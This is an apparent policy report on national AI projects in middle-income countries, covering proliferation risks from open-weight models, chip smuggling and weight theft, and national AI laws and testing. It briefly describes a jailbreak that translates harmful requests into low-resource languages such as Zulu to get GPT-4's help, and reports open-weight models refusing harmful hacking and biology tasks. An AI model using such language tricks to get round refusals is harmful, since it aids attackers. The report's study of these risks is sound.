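The best evidence concerns hacking. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The range is easier than a real network because nobody defends it and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

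By the autumn, a free model could do more damage. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the danger is exaggerated. He argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had happened in the month since its release. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the web language PHP, then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly kept to his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated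 the burden of adjusting. His stronger argument is that a working attack is only one step towards causing harm. The Firefox attack, for example, needs a victim to visit a web page planted by the attacker. A few quiet weeks are weak evidence that a capability is harmless, but the predicted disasters have not happened so far.

Less is known about biological weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Someone with answers to such questions would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

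Weak safeguards are therefore a fault of the free models that everyone can already use. National models mostly inherit the safeguards of the model they started from, and further training can weaken those, even unintentionally. But because the strong models are free, security officials worry less about a weak model with poor safeguards than about a strong one.

### Published national models

A criminal in Mumbai who wants help with hacking has no reason to choose an Indian model. Sarvam 105B is far weaker than the best open-weight models and could do hardly any of the command-line tasks that hacking depends on. For most dangerous purposes, then, publishing the weights of national models adds nothing to what is already available.

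Language ability is an exception, because Sunbird's Sunflower models and Sarvam 105B are strong in local languages, which is useful to fraudsters. The harm is real but limited, and it comes from the same ability the models were built to provide, so it justifies warning the public but not withholding the models.

Special training data could be another exception. Sarvam plans a much larger model for cybersecurity and designing biological molecules. If a government gave such a project secret records of software flaws, or unpublished data on dangerous pathogens, the resulting model could have capabilities that no free model offers. A state can avoid spreading them by keeping that model's weights private, and still publish everything else.

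### Clusters that nobody outside can see

Running a model takes chips as well as weights. One copy of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, needs at least 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If all 38,231 chips in India's compute portal were like the H100, they could hold nearly 1,100 copies, each working on many requests at once. A government that took over the portal could run thousands of AI agents for hacking or surveillance without any foreign company seeing what they were doing, which would be a real gain in the state's capability.

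It does much less for a gang. Without a committee's review, a user paying the full price can get 5,000 chip-hours, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3 for about six days, for around $8,000. A gang could do the same on a commercial cloud, or pay by the token at one of the companies that serve open-weight models. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The portal would give a gang little more than another place to run these models, and applicants there have to deal with the government.

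### Chips that end up elsewhere

Chips sold for one country's AI can also end up in another. In March, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send at least $2.5 billion of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. At $42,900 per installed H100, the price that Malagon and colleagues used for Brazil and Mexico, $2.5 billion would buy about 58,000 chips, about 50% more than India's whole portal has. Newer chips cost more, so the actual number of chips is probably lower.

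Restricted chips usually reach China through Southeast Asia. In November the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, described a network that moved Nvidia servers to China through Singapore and Malaysia and involved the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a Chinese company founded by a former Megaspeed executive had obtained restricted chips for a data centre in Shanghai. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS investigation that found some Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

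India has also been a route for AI chips, in this case to Russia. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai drug company had exported 1,111 Dell servers there, of a type that holds eight AI chips each.

On 3 December Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company did not want them to look inside some boxes. Huang also said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone diverting them and now has software to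 help locate its chips. Days later, Dainik Jagran reported a new American indictment alleging that a Chinese businessman and Megaspeed arranged shipments of Nvidia servers to China.

A buyer in China may be able to use the chips without moving them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained models on rented Nvidia servers there. Washington's November rule on third-party data centres targets this kind of business.

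These cases involve server dealers and commercial clouds, not state clusters. A university with a hundred chips in one room would notice if they disappeared. The risk is greater in hosting hubs such as Johor, where many companies own chips and rent them to customers they may know little about. The risk will also grow in India if, as the government plans, the portal's suppliers start renting to anyone in the world.

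China already has advanced AI, so smuggling doesn't bring a new state into the field. It could still affect everyone else, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. If smuggled or rented chips help them train better ones, the lag shrinks for every user, including the dangerous ones. This is probably the most important way middle-income countries could speed up proliferation, and it has little to do with their own models. Stricter controls also burden honest buyers, though. Hatz notes the criticism that a club of supplier states can deepen the divide between countries that have a technology and those that don't, which critics also say about the nuclear regime.

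### Frontier weights in foreign data centres

A closed model can spread through theft of its weights. Many governments want their citizens' data to stay in the country, and a company needs a copy of the weights there to process requests locally. A government that asks for both frontier AI and local processing is in effect asking for another copy that could be stolen.

Each copy of a model's weights is another target for theft. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It also defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on one large disk and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about six hours. The host government can also order local staff to give it access.

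The value of stealing a model depends on how far ahead it is of the free ones. A thief who took the best closed model in December would get a model about three months ahead of the free models in general ability and perhaps five to seven months ahead in hacking, and no one would monitor its use. A model that the company had not yet released would be worth more. Such a theft would help a hostile group more than anything a national project publishes, although few groups apart from states could carry it out.

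Companies can limit the loss from stolen weights by keeping their newest models in a few well-guarded places and serving older ones abroad. An old closed model's weights are hardly worth stealing once a free model has caught up with it. But other countries would then get the newest models later, or only over a connection to a foreign data centre, which is the dependence sovereign AI is supposed to reduce.

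### Trained people

People can spread skills that are not contained in files. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses Mexican drug cartels as an example of how fast practical know-how can spread. The cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Investigators later looked into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Those reports came after most of the growth, so they cannot explain it, and the skill was piloting, not AI.

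People working on national AI projects learn how to train large models. A gang doesn't need that skill, because hacking with AI only requires knowing how to use a model. A state does need it, in case foreign developers stop releasing open-weight models. So a team like Sarvam's adds to India's long-term capability but almost nothing to that of non-state groups inside India. Its members could move abroad and work for another government, but their experience would be with training runs far smaller than a frontier company's.

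### Armies and police

Governments can use their own AI against enemies or their own citizens, but they don't need a national model to start. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT, using about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to stop them.

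Some national projects now have a military purpose from the start. CNAS lists a French defence programme and a defence data platform in Ukraine, and the Indian startup ZenteiQ offers its small offline models for defence. Police forces can also buy AI tools from abroad. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that the Indian state of Maharashtra would extend an investigation assistant built on its cloud from 23 police stations to about 1,100.

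A foreign supplier can refuse to serve a government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips is constrained only by its own courts, parliament and press. Of all the channels, national AI makes the clearest difference here, because the policy is meant to remove the foreign supplier's veto. Whether that is dangerous depends on the government, since the independence that protects a democracy from foreign pressure also removes one of the few outside checks on a repressive state.

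### Smaller wars

Most work on AI and war concerns the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars deserve more attention. In their view, such wars could draw in the great powers, help terrorists and put poorly controlled AI systems into use. They write the chance that a given small war becomes a great-power war as

P = I × E × (1 − D)

where I is the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, E the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and D the chance that they manage to calm things down. Suppose that I is 20%, E is 10% and D is 95%. The chance of a great-power war is then 1 in 1,000. If D falls only to 90%, the chance doubles. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Kempkey and colleagues worry about anything that makes crises harder to calm. They expect autonomous weapons to leave less time for decisions and fake video to make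 it harder for rival governments to know what is happening. They also point out that India and Pakistan have great-power patrons on opposing sides for the first time, and that 2024 had 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since records began in 1946.

The argument is plausible, but Kempkey and colleagues say that their probabilities describe only whether a risk rises, not by how much, and they do not compare it numerically with the risk of a direct clash between great powers. All of their pathways assume that smaller states and armed groups get capable AI, which they say may come from open-weight releases. If it does, the added danger in those wars does not come from national projects.

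Domestic computing matters in a narrower way. A patron that supplies an army's AI over the internet can restrain its ally during a war by threatening to switch the AI off. An ally with its own chips and downloaded weights can keep using AI for years without the patron. Governments have good reasons to want this protection, but it weakens one of the restraints that Kempkey and colleagues care about.

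### Who gets protected

Spreading AI also helps defenders. AISI treats the lag between closed and free models as time to prepare, when organisations with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before free models can be used to exploit them. But only those with access can use that time, and Brazil is among the countries that have complained of lacking access.

Exclusion matters less than it seems for software that the whole world uses. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a user in Recife gets the same update as a user in Boston. The danger is the delay before users receive or install the update, and the work on GLM-5.3 shows how cheaply an attacker can exploit that delay.

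Foreign companies are unlikely to look for flaws in local software, such as a Brazilian state's tax portal or the code that connects a small Indian bank to UPI. The people who run those systems have to do it themselves, and many would not be allowed to send the code abroad. The spread of free models helps them, and Lambert is right that these models provide some balance. Since November, Brazilian defenders have been able to download a model about as good at attacking AISI's new ranges as the one that Washington withdrew in June. At the price Malagon and colleagues used, the 35 chips needed to hold a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $1.5 million.

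Attackers can download it too, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. According to Lambert, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the October wave strained emergency security teams. Poorer countries have fewer such teams. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. A middle-income government would therefore do better to spend its security money on a small cluster and a few dozen people who can find and repair flaws in its own systems than on trying to keep its national model secret.

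## Whether these countries adopt safety standards

Testing a national model can protect the people who use it, though keeping the model secret does little for security. Safety standards are stated practices for testing, documenting, securing or restricting AI models. A government can claim to have adopted them after signing a declaration, passing a law, setting up a body that can test models, or getting developers to test their models and publish the results. Governments often take some of these steps without the others. For example, a country can sign every available declaration and pass a law without anyone having tested its national model.

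### What governments have put in writing

The best evidence on laws and testing bodies comes from Schwab and colleagues' study of nineteen middle powers and the European Union. They read the laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills that these jurisdictions had published by 30 July 2026, looking for provisions on assessing risks that could harm a whole sector or society, testing models and checking claims about them, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

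A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to such models, like help with making biological weapons. When a complete search found nothing in an area, the researchers recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Even fewer provisions cover the steps that would force anyone to act.

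| Step | Jurisdictions, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Supports the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI | 16 |
| Has its own binding provisions on general-purpose AI | 10 |
| Has a public body that evaluates AI | 11 |
| Has such a body with power to act on what it finds | 1 (the EU) |
| Legally requires developers to evaluate their most capable models | 1, or 2 with South Korea |

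The last row is uncertain because Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation requirement for model developers, but they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as one. Either way, no middle-income country in the sample has such a requirement.

Testing rules are common but weak. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 testing provisions, of which six are binding. Ninety of the 136 let the organisation that built or uses the system do the testing itself. Most provisions name a type of test without setting a pass mark, so a developer could comply even if its model does badly on the test.

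The study counts what governments have written, which does not always reflect what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. The study also leaves out defence and most laws that cover AI without mentioning it, such as ordinary data protection law. The researchers acknowledge that the EU comes out best partly because the study's definitions draw on EU, OECD and G7 texts.

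### The middle-income countries in the sample

| Country | Binding provisions in force | Other documents | Evaluation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18, in criminal, court and election rules | General AI bill, not yet law | None |
| India | 1, in rules for online platforms | Guidelines and sector reports | AI Safety Institute, with no enforcement powers |
| Kenya | None | Strategy, code of practice and bill | None |
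| Nigeria | None | Bill | None |
| Peru | A criminal law | None | None |
| South Africa | None | Draft policy, withdrawn in April 2026 | None |

Brazil's 18 provisions are the second-largest body of binding law in the sample, but none requires developers to test their models. The most complete rules apply to the courts. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's judges, required courts to have the impact assessments of their AI systems audited and to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Schwab and colleagues found no other reporting rule outside the EU with both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. However, the reports go from one state body to another, so the public may learn little from them.

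Kenya and Nigeria have drafted much stricter rules than they have passed. Kenya's bill of February 2026 would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and both countries' bills would have a regulator accredit independent auditors. In the sample, only the Kenyan, Nigerian, Brazilian and Chilean bills would require developers to evaluate their models and assess the risks. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with less AI industry may be more willing to regulate it, but their sample is not enough to show whether this is true. A simpler explanation is that a strict bill commits a government to very little until parliament passes it.

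### India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam

India has chosen guidelines over a general AI law. Its 2025 AI Governance Guidelines call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and promise that organisations will not be penalised for reporting to it. Separately, India's computer emergency response team tells organisations to report cyberattacks, including those that use AI, within six hours. The one binding instrument is a February 2026 amendment to the rules for online platforms, which requires platforms to report certain offences to the authorities or lose their legal protection for what users post. None of these measures requires Sarvam or Soket to test a model before release.

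Kazakhstan went further and passed a general AI law. According to *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), it took effect on 18 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia. The law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), defines AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, so it can cover small systems as easily as large ones. *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* (Mammadov, 2026) lists manipulation, discrimination and recognising people's emotions without their consent among the banned uses. The riskiest systems, those in government bodies and critical sectors, must meet the same cybersecurity requirements as state systems. That would presumably include AlemLLM once the government connects it to eGov.

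Kazakhstan's AI law sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk, but the owner decides a system's class (EY, 2025). The owner of a national model is often the state. The ministry in charge emphasised that everyone involved in a system has to monitor it continuously and manage its risks, according to Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*. Continuous monitoring is more useful than a single check before launch, provided someone outside the project reads the results.

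Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It too has three risk levels and relies on suppliers to classify their own systems. Both countries' laws cover a national model because of how it is used, regardless of its size or how much computing power its developer used.

The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* reports that a bill that would add safety requirements for medical AI in Kazakhstan passed its first reading on 25 November. More than 700 health facilities already use AI applications, and one system for detecting strokes has analysed scans from over 23,500 patients since September 2025. Kazakhstan is adding safeguards after the rollout, as India and Kenya did with their identity systems, but this time parliament is acting without a court order.

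### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), it classifies systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights and sets rules for each level of risk. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where it remains.

In June 2026, Hugo Motta, the speaker of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, postponed the vote on the AI regulation bill until the two houses agreed on a text (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still writing his report. A companion government bill would create a national system for regulating AI. An opinion column in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned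 that the main bill could create legal uncertainty instead of the certainty it promises. In November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) noted that the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, which gives companies another reason to fight it.

Narrower rules may pass first. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate consumer bill in June. The bill would give people a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination. Those protections matter more to someone refused a loan than a rule about frontier models would, but a ministry could not use them to determine whether a model is safe to deploy.

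### Why training thresholds miss national models

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a developer can contest. South Korea and California both use 10²⁶, but South Korea's rules apply only if the model is also state of the art and poses severe risks. California's main duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold.

A national model trained from scratch falls below all these thresholds. The table compares estimates of training compute with two of them, and the last row uses the earlier assumptions about Sarvam's planned model.

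| Training run | FLOP | Share of EU threshold | Share of Californian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 (India) | 1 × 10²³ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 2% |
| Ambitious national run, the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3% |
| Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model | 7 × 10²⁴ | 70% | 7% |

A well-funded project could reach the EU's threshold. Sarvam's planned model would cross it with about 17 trillion tokens of training text, slightly more than the 16 trillion the company used for its 30B model. At DeepSeek's efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 9.3 million H100 hours and cost around $15 million at the unsubsidised price on India's portal. Reaching California's threshold would cost ten times as much.

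Models adapted from foreign ones are less likely to be covered by the EU's rules. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Sherkala's extra training used about 0.3% of the original compute, a hundredth of the limit. The rules also apply only to models offered in the EU, so a Kazakh model that serves only Kazakhstan would not be covered, whatever its size.

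This gap matters less than it seems because the thresholds are meant to catch models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and today's national models are too weak for that. They are more likely to give wrong answers about medicine or benefits, or harmful answers in languages that foreign testers don't read. Rules on how models are used can catch these faults whatever the model's size, so the approach in Kazakhstan and Vietnam suits national models better than a threshold would.

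A specialised model is the exception, because training on dangerous biological data could make even a small model a threat. The relevant test would measure how much the model adds to what a malicious user could already do. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two documents in the sample, one from the EU and one from the UK.

### What developers publish

The developers of national models publish many scores for ability and far less about safety.

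| Model | What its developers published |
|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (India) | Describes training on refusals of harmful requests; its headline scores cover knowledge, coding and Indian languages |
| EKA-1 (India) | No safety results at release |
| Sherkala (Kazakhstan) | Describes safety training with data written for Kazakh |
| AlemLLM (Kazakhstan) | Average scores on six standard ability tests |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | Warns on early releases that the models had no safety training and that users should do their own |
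| Sabiá-65B (Brazil) | Scores on 14 Portuguese ability tests; trained only to continue text, with no training in refusing |

Sahabat-AI's warning is honest, but it leaves the safety work to schools and small companies that are less able to do it than Indosat or GoTo. Sherkala's team did the most on language. Other researchers have since built Qorǵau, a set of harmful requests in Kazakh and Russian, and found notable differences in safety between models. A ministry in Astana could use it to test every model it is considering, as it can use KazMMLU to compare their knowledge.

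Safety tests in English can miss failures in other languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. An attacker who could try several of these languages got usable help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but testing in English is still not enough for a national model, because most of its users will write in the language that its base model's developer tested least.

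Basic tests of this kind are cheap. If a developer put 1,000 harmful requests to a model in each of India's 22 official languages and the answers averaged 500 tokens, the 11 million tokens of output would cost about $3 at Sarvam's price. Reading the answers would cost more. At a minute each, it would take about 17 hours per language, or 367 hours in total. The total cost is still tiny next to the roughly $1.3 million of chip time that EKA-1 needed, so money does not explain why a developer would skip these tests.

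### Who could do the testing

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a central hub working with universities and other research institutions. Like the institutes in Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia, it has no enforcement powers. This is a serious weakness with closed models, which an institute can test only as far as the company allows. But developers of national models usually publish the weights, so India's institute could download Sarvam 105B and test it without permission, as British and American officials did with China's Kimi K3. It could not order Sarvam to fix any problems it found, but it could publish the results, and the government could consider them when it next allocates subsidised chips.

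Few middle-income countries have taken part in international work on test methods. Safety institutes from ten members founded a network for this in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya was the only middle-income founder, but Schwab and colleagues found no evaluation body there. India, which was not among the ten, helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, but Singh and Sengupta argue that it lacks the institutions to influence international technical standards. In October a Kazakh expert in Ак Жайык urged Kazakhstan to build its own expertise and help write safety standards, partly so that its products can sell abroad.

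Most of the poorer governments that the World Bank surveyed cannot properly check whether their AI systems work, let alone whether they are safe. Evidence from elsewhere does not make up for this. In health care, for example, the World Bank finds that only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Bank considers voluntary standards a good starting point, but warns that market forces may not be enough and that rules do little to protect people if governments cannot enforce them.

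### How standards could travel

A national model can inherit safeguards from the model it starts from, but this is the least reliable way to get them. Developers often publish two versions of a model, one from before and one from after they train it to refuse harmful requests. Only the later version has refusals to pass on, and those learned mostly in English may not carry over to a language such as Javanese. Someone therefore has to test the finished model, whichever version it was built on.

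Procurement is more promising, because a government can make demands of its suppliers without a new law. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major update. The check after an update is especially useful, since a supplier can change the model behind a service without the buyer noticing. Anton Leicht, a writer on middle powers, distinguishes such demands for evidence from rules that favour domestic suppliers, which Leicht considers a step towards protectionism. A ministry that wants the best model should require the same evidence from Sarvam and OpenAI.

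Supervisors of banks and insurers have similar leverage over the companies they license. In their sample, Schwab and colleagues found 55 non-binding provisions that an authority could enforce in practice, 15 of them in guidance from financial regulators in the UAE, South Korea, Britain and Israel. A bank that ignores its supervisor can expect questions at the next inspection. In India, a central bank committee recommended adversarial testing and independent audits of AI in finance, but that remains a proposal. But banks have to report fraud and data breaches, so regulators may never learn of an AI failure that causes neither.

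Shared tests suit countries that cannot afford their own institute. Singapore publishes free testing tools and a guide for checking applications built on language models. The testing network has also run joint exercises in several languages, including Swahili and Telugu, spoken in southern India. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda can all use a Swahili test set, and Brazil, Angola and Mozambique can share one in Portuguese. But developers can train on public tests, so institutes need to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

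Chip sales offer the most leverage, but the United States has mostly used them to control who gets the chips and how well buyers guard them. An export licence could also require the buyer to publish safety tests of any model it trains. This would be hard to enforce once the chips were installed, and buyers might see it as a way to protect American companies from competition. A government that subsidises chips for its own developers is better placed to impose such a requirement. India could refuse further subsidised chip time to a developer that had not published a safety report in Indian languages, and the developer would have few cheaper alternatives.

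### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The Brussels effect is the idea that EU rules become global ones. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or other governments may copy EU law.

Companies spread EU privacy standards abroad because, once they had rebuilt their data systems to meet the EU's data protection law, they had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. In a 2026 analysis discussed by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that AI is different because, once a model is trained, its developer can sell it everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

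Some duties in the EU's code probably protect people outside Europe, while others may not. If a company tests a frontier model for biological risks or trains it to refuse dangerous requests because of the code, a user in Nairobi benefits too. But the company can send its incident reports and risk assessments to the EU's AI Office and nobody else. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and in 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to extend it to everyone. A national model gains nothing from the code unless its developer signs it or sells in Europe, and a fine-tuned model keeps only the safeguards that survive the fine-tuning.

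Governments have copied the structure of EU law more than its strictest rules. Brazil's bill and the laws in Kazakhstan and Vietnam all sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. But in the sample studied by Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU that has followed it in setting special duties for the most capable models. Chile tried to copy more, but two Chilean experts told the researchers that they expected its bill to go no further in its present form. One of them said the bill was closely modelled on the EU's law and that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

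Leicht concludes that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers and should instead regulate how people use AI. Most already regulate use. Of the 127 bans in the sample, 90 are on uses and only 24 on capabilities. Regulating use is sensible for national models and for most everyday harms. But a government can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it, whereas a developer can test for a dangerous capability before release.

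A middle-income country could still benefit somewhat from the EU's enforcement powers. Iradukunda suggests that governments record serious incidents using the categories in the EU's code and share them with the AI Office, which can demand information from developers, run its own tests and order a model off the European market. A Kenyan regulator has little hope of forcing a Californian company to fix its model, but its evidence could help the EU do so. But European officials would decide which of Kenya's complaints to pursue, and Iradukunda warns that the richer side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships.

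## Effects on international agreements about advanced AI

The mildest form of international coordination on AI is sharing information, as when a Kenyan regulator sends incident reports to Brussels. Governments can also agree on common tests, so that a regulator in Nairobi can interpret a result from Singapore. They can limit development, for instance by capping the compute a developer may use to train a model. And they can verify compliance by inspecting data centres or tracking chips.

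A few willing countries can start sharing information and tests, and others can join later. Limits on advanced AI are harder to establish because one state that ignores a limit can undo much of its effect, and no government will accept a burdensome limit without some way to check that its rivals are complying. Governments have not yet agreed on any international limit on advanced AI or any system for verifying one.

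### Two arguments about national AI

The pessimistic argument is that sovereign AI makes such an agreement harder to reach:

1. A limit on advanced AI works only if every state that could break it takes part.
2. National AI projects add to the number of such states, and to the sites that inspectors have to visit.
3. A government that has paid for its own AI will claim a right to build it, and will be harder to persuade.

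If each state whose consent is essential has a 90% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them agree is 81% with two states but only 35% with ten.

The optimistic argument is that sovereign AI makes an agreement easier to reach:

1. The United States and China will not trust each other's inspectors, so a treaty needs skilled people from other countries.
2. States that run clusters and train models acquire such people.
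3. States with their own AI have a stake in the rules, and something to offer or withhold in the bargaining.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that national programmes can either hinder or help international agreements. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty recognises only five nuclear-armed states. Brazil and Argentina were also outside the treaty when they created a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. They could do this because their own nuclear programmes had given them trained staff.

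The lower a limit on AI training compute, the more states could break it. No national project would be affected by a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, or by the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would come close to the latter. A limit of 10²⁴ would be low enough for South Korea's A.X K1 to exceed it. A high limit therefore needs the consent of few states besides the United States and China, while a low one needs many more.

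The number of relevant states will also grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, in a little over three years a national training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, provided the national team knows the newer methods.

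The extra inspection work created by sovereign AI projects looks manageable. CNAS's index lists roughly 110 infrastructure projects, compared with at least 775 data centre projects of all kinds outside the United States. State projects are also easier to find than private ones, because governments announce them.

Optimists are right in principle that running large AI clusters teaches skills useful for inspection. People who have run them know that training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while inference lets small groups of chips work separately. An inspector could use that difference to tell whether a data centre is training models or running them. But few middle-income governments have assigned people with this experience to testing or inspection.

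### Leicht's criticism

Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that middle powers can restrain American and Chinese developers from outside. Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this hope was always weak and is now untenable.

Leicht's first reason is that outside pressure no longer works. A law that makes foreign companies change their behaviour in return for market access works best the first time, while few politicians are paying attention. AI is now a major political issue, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules on its companies. If an EU rule became a real burden, a developer could ask Washington to retaliate. Leicht thinks the UN is weaker still, because it cannot act against a major power that objects. Leicht also thinks most decision-makers have not noticed a 2025 call at the UN for "red lines" on AI.

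Leicht gives some credit to a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for admitting that real leverage would involve middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht considers this unworkable because every member of such a coalition could gain a lot by leaving it.

The second reason is that the attempt does damage, because governments stop listening to advocates who want them to use their limited leverage on a global cause, and American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a foreign idea. Leicht would rather middle powers defended themselves against misuse, protected their economies and avoided conflicts that could upset relations between the great powers. States that grew stronger this way might one day influence AI development.

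On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht has since said that countries without frontier models get all of the risk and few of the benefits. Leicht proposed that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is about 500 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, so the plan is of little use to most middle-income countries.

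The criticism is strongest on limits, which need American and Chinese consent, and much weaker on information and tests, because any government can test a published model without permission. Schwab and colleagues add that the middle powers in their sample, which mostly regulate the use of AI, have already made the change that Leicht recommends.

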